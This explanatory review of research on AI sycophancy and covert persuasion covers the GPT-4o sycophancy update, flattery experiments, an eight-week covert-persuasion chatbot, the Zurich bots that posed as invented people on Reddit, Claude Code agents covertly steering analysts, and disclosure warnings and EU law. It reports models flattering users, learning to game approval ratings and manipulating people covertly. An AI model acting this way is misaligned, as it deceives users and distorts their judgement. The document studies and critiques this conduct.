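OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to take hands-on testing more seriously and to run trials with volunteers before some releases. It had said in its first statement that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. According to the Associated Press report in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy when researchers published a critical study of it in March 2026.

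A later test suggests that the problem persists. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a newer and smaller OpenAI model. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test, compared with 54.8% when its instructions put accuracy first. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, its accuracy was 59.6% without those instructions and 81.9% with them. A developer could make this model much less sycophantic just by changing its instructions, but users might not like the change.

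### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 AI models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (March 2026). They first gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

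They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat their actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

People who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had talked to the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to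 the approving one.

Disapproval could have caused part of these differences, so they don't show the effect of flattery alone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with one designed to present several views without taking sides, and reports that the effects extended to how people experienced talking to other humans.

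A sycophantic chatbot can also mislead people without praising them, by repeatedly offering examples that fit what they already think. Suppose someone guesses that a hidden rule is "even numbers in rising order" when it is really "any numbers in rising order". If the chatbot offers only even numbers, every example will seem to confirm the guess. The examples can all be true, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) likewise models sycophancy as a sampling problem.

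Naveed and Fain found less effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini, either in its default version or instructed to be accurate, mildly flattering or extremely flattering. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their minds, though people who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the default one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect. A policy debate is also less personal than a quarrel with a friend, where people may have more to gain from hearing they were right.

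In that study, people found the accurate chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default one. But they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the default, and the most flattering one was right only 8.7% of the time on the test with repeated pressure. If this holds more widely, training on users' ratings would push a model to be less frank, but might do little to make it more flattering than it already is.

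### Whether people recognise flattery

Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the approving chatbot higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that participants described the approving and disapproving chatbots as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. The researchers didn't ask participants directly whether the chatbot was flattering them, and each person used only one version. But the comments suggest that many took the chatbot's approval for an independent opinion.

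Dan Jurafsky, who co-wrote the study, says in The Indian Express' *Top AI chatbots endorsed harmful user behaviour in 51% of cases* that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. In the bookshop, by contrast, most people said they had noticed no bias at all.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) states that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, citing a study of Reddit discussions, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026). But those discussions can't show how often people miss sycophancy, because people who miss it don't post about it. They are more useful for showing how people catch it. Users compared answers from different chatbots or tested whether one chatbot stayed consistent. A person who has one conversation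 and takes the advice has no such comparison. Noshin and colleagues also found that people facing trauma or isolation often sought affirmation on purpose, so recognising sycophancy doesn't always lead people to resist it.

### A familiar weakness and an unplanned goal

The GPT-4o update is probably the best real example of training that exploited a human weakness, in this case the desire for agreement and praise, without anyone setting out to find one. This weakness was already well known, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update.

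Training on users' approval may also have led chatbots to use other shortcuts. If a subtler habit of wording also raised ratings, neither a sycophancy test nor a list of known tactics would detect it, and users would have no reason to complain. No one has found such a habit so far, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

OpenAI also used approval as a training target, not as a goal it told the model to pursue. As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI wanted people to become angrier or more impulsive. This is closer to Altman's later worry about a model that changes people's minds without being told to. A company could use the same method to pursue a goal of its choosing just by rewarding something else, such as purchases. But training on approval also limits how hard a chatbot can push, since users who resent the pressure give it poor ratings. A chatbot trained only on sales would lack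 that limit, unless annoyed customers stopped buying.

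## Covert persuasion outside the laboratory

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the topic, paid people to pay attention, and measured the result within the hour. Two field experiments came closer to ordinary life. In one, people used a covertly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks. In the other, AI accounts posed as humans on an internet forum for four months.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

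In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

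Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument about politics.

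An average this low could mean that the covert arguments were weak or that few people heard them. The chatbot could argue only when someone brought the policy up, so users who wanted recipes or help with a spreadsheet may never have heard an argument. If everyone heard the arguments, covert persuasion was about a tenth as effective as the open conversation. If only 9% of people heard them (0.034 ÷ 0.36), it was just as effective on those people. The difference matters for whether people resist hidden influence, because those who never heard an argument had nothing to resist. It doesn't matter for an election, where the average effect is what changes the vote.

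The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier opinions. The true effect of covert persuasion could therefore be zero or more than twice the estimate, though it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

The open conversation came after people had used the ordinary chatbot, so the researchers probably measured its effect before it had faded. Effects like this mostly wear off within months. A fairer test would compare the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion with what remains of an open conversation's effect some weeks later, and the gap would probably be smaller.

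The size of the shift also does not show whether people noticed anything. A user who spotted the slant and discounted it would end up with the same opinion as one who never raised the subject with the AI.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. A reply that changes someone's mind earns a mark called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used the forum to test AI persuasion without telling the users involved. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe how the experiment worked and analyse the comments it left behind.

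The researchers ran 34 accounts, which posted more than 1,500 comments. For each comment, their system wrote 16 possible replies, had a language model judge them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others took account of the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's old posts. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that had earned deltas. The researchers had told the AI not to make ethics a priority.

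The accounts posed as invented people. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The accounts reportedly persuaded people better than 98% of the forum's real users did. Linch points out that GPT-4o's written arguments ranked only at about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate them against human ones from a similar source. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, and an average account posted about 46 comments. If those totals are typical, between 13% and 26% of comments earned a delta.

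This rate is high but hard to interpret. All three kinds of reply came from AI, so there were no randomly assigned human replies to show how often a careful person would have earned a delta in the same discussions. A typical AI comment was 226 words long and was chosen from 16 drafts, while some of the forum's users write only a quick two lines. The people who awarded the deltas had asked strangers to change their minds. A delta records only what they were willing to say that day, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. Forum members also asked how the researchers knew they were always dealing with humans rather than other bots.

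Linch finds the test more realistic than most because it was unethical, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as a forecast of what such people could do, but the lying also makes the result less informative about the AI's skill at persuasion. A first-hand account from a rape victim or a counsellor is relevant evidence if it is true, so a reader who believes a false one and gives it some weight is still reasoning sensibly. Swindlers have long invented identities, and explaining why this works does not require an undiscovered psychological weakness.

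The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts used in it, the preprint became unavailable, and the study's principal investigator received a formal warning. Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract describes a backlash that halted the experiment, but according to the dates in the same paper, the experiment had ended before people objected.

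So the forum found out about the operation because the researchers disclosed it. Individual users may have been suspicious, but any suspicions failed to stop it for four months, even though it broke the forum's rules against undisclosed bots. The researchers hid who was arguing, but not that someone was, since everyone on r/ChangeMyView expects replies to challenge their opinion. A covertly biased assistant also has to hide its purpose, because people expect it to be helping them.

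### What the comments did

After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed had a Llama model label each comment for its use of identity, its claims to authority, and eight cognitive biases from Daniel Kahneman's work. The table lists the most common results.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the person or corrected them | 93.3% |
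| Cited an outside source, such as a study or a law | 74.8% |
| Conceded something or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Claimed authority from experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to a social group or the reader's identity | 46.1% |
| Judged how common something is from a vivid case (availability) | 43.8% |
| Claimed an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Judged by resemblance to a type (representativeness) | 40.5% |
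| Answered an easier question than the one at issue (attribute substitution) | 40.4% |
| Claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed | 27.2% |
| Dismissed evidence against its own side (confirmation bias) | 24.4% |

The typical AI comment therefore granted a point, disagreed with the rest, and supported the disagreement with a source or a story. Earlier studies of human replies on the forum found that most made no claim to authority and that agreement was about as common as disagreement. The AI comments were more combative and relied more on outside sources, but Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that a comparison with human replies in the same discussions would be better evidence.

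Some of the labels are applied loosely. The 46.1% figure for identity is supposed to cover references to the reader's own characteristics, but the published examples include a comment that mentions teenagers and another that mentions American tourists. Much of that 46.1% may not involve tailoring a message to a person.

The results on biases need the most care. Jaidka and Ahmed describe the comments as full of cues that trigger readers' biases, but the model labelled biased reasoning in the comments, not its effect on readers. Someone who argues from one vivid case may mislead a reader or may just be arguing badly, and the analysis does not compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't. It also has no human baseline for the biases, and people on internet forums often use anecdotes too. The labels look fairly reliable. Two human annotators agreed with the model about 95% of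 the time, though on the same examples the researchers had used to improve its instructions.

The experiment may also have used an unknown shortcut, because the GPT-4o version trained on successful comments could have learned any pattern that had earned deltas in the past, including patterns nobody has named. But the archive doesn't record which comments came from that version, so nobody outside the original team can examine them separately.

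### Getting anyone to listen

Three writers argued in the autumn of 2026 that persuasive skill isn't what limits AI's influence. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and considers getting someone's attention hard. Tadepalli says the usual experiment makes persuasion easier, because participants have agreed to give their attention to long, dense messages and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. Linch rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general. Although AI has beaten experts in typed conversation, Linch gives more weight to how little effect it seems to have had in the world. David Rand, who has run several of the laboratory studies, makes a similar point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), saying that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it.

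Much of the evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

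This evidence is weaker than it looks. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and any effect from earlier in the campaign would already have shown up in the polls. More importantly, most of the advertisements just used AI to make video cheaply. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one that put four left-wing politicians in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. Viewers couldn't argue with it, it didn't adapt to them, and it wasn't at all covert, so we can infer very little about chatbots from its failure.

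Campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is a much better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations. In another case that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the voters whom a campaign targeted replied, and only 10% to 20% of those were still engaged after an hour. If such a campaign texted a million people, 17,000 would reply. Suppose they were all as easy to move as the participants in the eight-week experiment who had an open conversation. A shift of 21 percentage points among them would be about 3,600 people, or 0.36% of those texted. The real figure would probably be lower, since most people who reply don't stay for a full conversation.

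Paying to reach an audience also uses up much of the money a campaign saves by using a chatbot. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The remaining saving is useful to a campaign but too small to transform politics.

Covert operations by foreign governments have also struggled to reach people. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Before the midterms, the research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, who co-wrote the analysis of the Reddit comments, told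 CNA that operations must first reach an audience and that most small ones will probably fail to do so.

People who realise that someone wants to persuade them may also turn away. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in Britain and the United States saw persuasive outreach as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. Persuasive outreach also made British participants less willing to take part. The American result was in the same direction but just missed statistical significance. These findings support the argument about attention and give persuaders a reason to hide their intent.

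### When the audience is already there

All these senders had to find an audience. The Zurich researchers didn't, because members of r/ChangeMyView had asked for arguments. The company behind a popular assistant doesn't have to either, because users bring the assistant their questions every day.

For such a company, even the tiny effect in the eight-week experiment could add up. A shift of 1 percentage point across a million users is 10,000 people, nearly three times as many as the texting campaign would win over on generous assumptions. The covert chatbot was far less persuasive per person, but the texting campaign lost 98% of its audience at the start. If half of a country's voters used an assistant like this, and 1 in 100 of those users switched candidates as a result, the gap between the two candidates would change by 1 percentage point, which would decide some close elections. This assumes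 that the 1-point effect is real, that votes move as easily as opinions on one policy, and that the assistant pushes everyone the same way.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which AI also influences a person's friends, colleagues and social media, so that avoiding it may be impossible. Getting the person's attention would then be no obstacle, but this is a forecast about systems much more pervasive than those in any of these experiments.

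People also seldom challenge an assistant they chose to consult, perhaps because their guard is down. A Rutgers University study of about 40 million messages found that users objected to answers in 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%, according to Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*. Some users surely doubted an answer without saying so, and many of the answers were presumably right.

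An experiment by Anthropic, reported in Russian in Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, indicates how strong hidden influence can be when the subject is bound to come up. Fifty professional analysts used the company's Claude Code agent to judge whether an advice programme at a fictitious farming cooperative had made farms more productive. They had to make four decisions about method, each between two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss had determined which option each agent would favour.

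The analysts' decisions matched the agent's preference 86% of the time. Without influence, the coin toss would have produced a match half the time, so the agent's preference determined roughly 72% of the decisions ((86 − 50) ÷ 50). Analysts who already had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts regarded the final recommendation as mainly their own, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who credited it. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often cannot identify what influenced their judgments.

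The agents had instructions to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against them, so the analysts were hearing real arguments for reasonable options. The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than an ordinary agent's would be. The agent had much less influence on whether analysts recommended expanding the programme, a decision for which they had their own results and a fixed threshold. When the agent supported expansion, 54% were in favour, compared with 36% when it opposed it. Still, these were specialists doing the kind of work they do for a living, and the influence was far larger than in the eight-week experiment. The obvious difference is that the analysts could not finish the task without discussing the decisions the agent was trying to influence.

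### Would anyone see it working?

The lack of observed effects doesn't settle whether covert campaigns work, because we only know about the ones that somebody caught. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may have gone unnoticed, and that the people they targeted have a reason to keep quiet. A clumsy operation whose accounts mostly reply to each other is also easier to catch than one that blends in.

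This reply can explain away any lack of evidence, though, so it shouldn't count for much unless something limits it, such as the size of the effect. A hidden campaign that moved a national vote by ten points would create a discrepancy in the polls that people would try to explain, even if they never found the cause. One that moved it by half a point would be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error. What happened in 2026 is therefore decent evidence against very powerful covert persuasion on a national scale, but hardly any evidence against the weak kind.

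Researchers can also look for influence in an assistant's answers by comparing what it tells different people. Just before the midterms, a team at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers used memory, then rated them for partisan slant. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The slant came from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT made an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for advice.

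An audit of 160 people detected the difference, which was too small for any user to notice in a single answer. The audit is preliminary, and it measured the answers without testing whether they changed anyone's opinion. Because the answers slanted towards each person's existing side, they would tend to confirm people's views rather than change them, and the effects on the two parties would partly cancel out. An operator with a goal could instead push everyone in the same direction.

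The audit worked because a judge can recognise slant. An unknown shortcut might leave no such sign, and finding it would take a randomised comparison of what people later believe or do. According to CITP Blog, between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how the question is asked. The companies therefore have plenty of people to compare, but outsiders have to recruit their own, and even the 3,160 in the eight-week experiment are too few to measure a 1-point shift reliably.

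### A better persuader and an easier subject

Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that was built to argue covertly but had not learned from thousands of earlier users which covert replies worked. Such training could plausibly strengthen the effect, but the increase would have to be very large to matter. The largest gain from persuasion training in the laboratory was 51%, which would raise the effect here from 0.034 standard deviations to about 0.05. Training also needs feedback, and a covert political chatbot would have to keep asking people what they thought of a tax, which would tend to reveal its purpose.

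The choice of subject probably matters more. One economic policy is a narrow test, since people may rarely discuss it with a chatbot and may have already heard most of the arguments. The chatbot also had to argue against each person's existing view, whereas a real campaign would start with many supporters and could concentrate on the undecided. In the bookshop experiment, every conversation was about the product for sale, most people had no firm preference, and covert persuasion determined about a quarter of choices. The analysts' decisions were similar in this respect. On this evidence, covert influence is a more immediate concern in shopping, advice and office work, where people ask for a recommendation and have to act on it, than in politics, where most already have an opinion and came to the chatbot for something else.

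## Warnings, labels and the European ban on hidden influence

People who wouldn't notice hidden influence may still resist it if they are warned. Two papers from August and September 2026 tested this with chatbots that argued for a political position. Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no measurable difference, but telling people that it was trying to persuade them, or might be, cut its effect roughly in half. European law now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, as the ineffective label did. It also bans some hidden influence, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

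### Recognising an attempt to persuade

The usual explanation of why warnings work comes from marketing research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use, and how to cope with them. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits her. She may take this as a friendly opinion about the jacket, but if she remembers that the assistant earns commission, she will see it mostly as a sign that the assistant wants a sale. She may then ignore the compliment, ask a friend, or buy the jacket anyway because she likes it. Recognising a persuasion attempt and its aim tends to make people resist more, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

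Recognising persuasion also takes some effort. The lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise a 2000 paper by Campbell and Kirmani, who found that whether people infer a persuader's motive depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A warning can bring the idea to mind, but it can't give more capacity to someone working through a 300-word reply that arrived in under a second.

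### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each person exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the facts-and-evidence instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, which also told it not to reveal its goal. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card labelled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner during it. A third group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about each person's group, so it couldn't adapt.

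Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any difference below 3.7 points as negligible, and the data ruled out a larger effect of the label in either direction.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But they learned nothing new from it, since 98 to 99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, said they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label also remembered seeing one.

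The survey had presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no disclosure had some reason to expect persuasion, but this did not protect them much. The longer card added details, perhaps the most striking being that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal. People may have resisted because they understood what the chatbot was doing, or because they disliked its secrecy. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who saw the longer card saw all of it.

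People who saw the instructions said they had mentally argued back more. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A campaign would therefore have good reason to keep its instructions private unless the law required disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

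Some of the reduction may come from underreporting, because someone who has just read that a chatbot was secretly instructed to persuade them may not want to admit that it succeeded. The researchers required everyone to stay for at least two rounds, but in ordinary life some people would read the card and leave.

### A general warning worked about as well

A company with something to hide won't publish its chatbot's instructions, so a warning would be more useful if someone else could give it without knowing them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short paragraph of this kind. They told people that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

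In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if the person was near the middle. Without a warning, people moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's side. The general warning reduced this movement by 46%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 58%.

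Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot had been instructed to take. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points and the warning that named the side reduced it by 3.5, which was not a significant difference. Each estimate had a margin of error of more than 3 points either way, so naming the side could have helped somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

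The specific warning might not have helped because a chatbot that argues against someone's view reveals its direction in its first message anyway. The aims of the shopping assistant in the bookshop experiment and the chatbot in the eight-week study were much less obvious. Naming the direction could be more useful against covert persuaders like these, but neither warning experiment tested one.

The result for the general warning also partly addresses the worry that people only reported resisting, because the main measure in the housing experiment included a choice about which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. But the other four questions in that measure asked for opinions.

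Both papers tested people minutes after they had read the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. People would probably pay little attention to a sentence that had appeared under every chatbot's reply for a year.

### Why the bookshop's labels did so little

The bookshop labels look like an exception. They lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by less than 6 points. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall would be about 15 points, less than half of the assistant's effect, so the labels protected people less than the political warnings did.

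Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's explanation for the failed AI label, that it gave people no new information, only partly fits the shoppers, who did learn which books the assistant was promoting. But sponsored products are familiar in online shopping, so the label may not have changed what they thought of the assistant. It didn't quote any secret instructions, and it may have looked like an ordinary disclosure by an honest shop.

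The "Sponsored" label also covered only the promoted book, although the assistants steered people partly by describing the other books unfavorably. A shopper who sees the label may discount the praise beside it. She has no similar reason to doubt a lukewarm description of an unlabeled book, even though the same assistant wrote both to sell the same product. A better warning would say that the assistant had slanted all five descriptions.

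Shoppers may also have had little reason to resist. Someone looking for a thriller needs to choose something and doesn't have to give up an opinion to do it, as they might when accepting a chatbot's argument about housing policy. If the promoted book sounds good, knowing that a publisher paid for the recommendation isn't much of a reason to reject it. Disclosure also gave no measurable protection to the people choosing between two investment funds, perhaps because they knew the adviser might be biased but not which way to correct for it.

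### More discerning, or only more sceptical?

A good warning would make people resist misleading claims and still accept sound ones. Both papers measured how much people's views changed, but not whether warned people became better at telling sound claims from misleading ones.

Suppose an accurate chatbot and a misleading one each move people by 10 points. One kind of warning cuts both effects to 5 points. Another cuts the accurate chatbot's effect to 9 and the misleading one's to 2. The average effect falls by about half in both cases, but only the second warning makes people more discerning. To tell the two kinds of warning apart, researchers would have to randomly assign both the warning and the chatbot's accuracy.

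Orchinik and Rand checked whether their warning damaged trust in generative AI in general. It lowered trust by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points. They take this as a sign that the protection was at least partly targeted. The result suggests that the warning won't put people off using AI, but a person can still trust AI in general while discounting everything one chatbot says, including the parts that are true.

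Earlier results make simple scepticism the more likely explanation. Participants in the debater study were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims, and if people can't tell which claims are false, a warning can hardly help them reject only those. The warning's effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiments also didn't vary detectably between topics, as we would expect if people discounted everything by about the same amount. The lack of variation is weak evidence, since the researchers did not choose topics on which the chatbot's arguments differed in quality.

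Some scepticism about true claims is reasonable, though. A chatbot instructed to argue for one side will give the ten best facts for that side and leave out the ten best against it. Each fact may be accurate, but the list is little evidence of which side has the stronger case. People who judge a case by the number of arguments for it should stop doing so when they learn that the speaker would have produced a long list regardless, and a warning that leads them to stop corrects a real mistake.

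Warnings could also weaken chatbots used to correct false beliefs. Other researchers have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a warning that halved this effect would leave more people believing something false. Orchinik and Rand note that their warning might work differently in such cases, because most of their questions had reasonable arguments on both sides. A public health agency that used a chatbot and disclosed its aim might also lose some of its audience's goodwill, as the campaigns in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did.

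### Can a warning stop something people don't notice?

Both successful warnings concerned chatbots whose arguments people could dispute, but there is no argument to dispute when a shortcut works through the order of options or a faint pattern in a photograph.

Marketing research offers a little evidence on this. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses, who tend to be warier of sales tactics, with people who focus on possible gains. When an advertisement gave no obvious sign of manipulative intent, the two groups judged the brand about equally, so wariness apparently didn't help without something to trigger it. Prompting the less wary people to suspect manipulation made them react like the warier ones, which suggests that a warning can partly replace a wary temperament. But people could recognise these intentions once they thought to look.

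Research on known biases is a better guide, because people can learn exactly what to watch for. In the 1990s, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned people that a number they had just seen might influence their next estimate, but the warning did not eliminate this anchoring effect. People also don't readily accept that a bias applies to them. Emily Pronin and colleagues told participants who had just rated themselves as better than average that people tend to do this. Most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate.

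Training works better than a simple warning. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people either watch a video about several biases or play a computer game that let them practise and gave personal feedback. Both reduced the biases, the game more than the video, and some of the benefit lasted at least two months. So knowing about a bias can reduce it, especially with practice, but seldom removes it. Nobody could design such a course for a shortcut researchers haven't identified, because it needs examples and correct answers.

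To correct for an influence, a person needs a rough idea of which way it pushes and how hard. Someone who knows only that her bathroom scales are wrong can't work out her weight from the reading, but she can use different scales. A general warning about hidden influence could similarly help by leading people to rely less on a single adviser. They might write down what they want before asking a chatbot, put the same question to a rival company's chatbot, or wait a day before paying. As with tossing a coin in the button game, they can do these things without knowing how the influence works.

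These precautions take time, and most people won't use them for a $7 book. They also fail if rival chatbots share a slant, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar ratings from users. Researchers could easily run a direct test by warning half the players in the button game that a program was trying to steer them, without saying how, and checking whether those players chose the target less often.

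### What the European ban covers

People can't take precautions against every possible influence, which is one argument for banning the worst kinds. The European Union does this in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, the law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024. The article prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" in certain harmful ways. A breach has to meet four conditions:

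- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

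In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines explaining how it interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Exploiting an unknown shortcut could easily meet the condition about techniques. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define a technique as subliminal if it can influence people while they remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions. Examples include images flashed too quickly to notice, pictures hidden inside other pictures, and drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. The definition doesn't require psychologists to have already described the technique.

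The definition is so wide that it could cover much ordinary advertising, since few people know how an advertisement works on them. The ban is narrower mainly because of its other conditions. It does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission takes to mean being open about the aim and giving people relevant, accurate information they can weigh for themselves.

The ban also covers influence that people notice. The Commission points to a passage in the Act's preamble about people who are aware of an attempt to influence them but can't control or resist its effect. So a company could not defend itself just by showing that its customers knew about the attempt.

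The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and that legislators widened it to include systems that have this effect unintentionally. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get higher ratings in training, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations did. Manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental is exempt if the company has taken suitable steps to prevent harm.

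### How much harm is significant?

The harm condition excludes most of the cases that researchers have tested. A shopper who ends up with a different thriller or an investor who loses 6 pence has hardly suffered significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. A chatbot that encourages suicide or causes users large financial losses by selling them fraudulent products would meet the condition.

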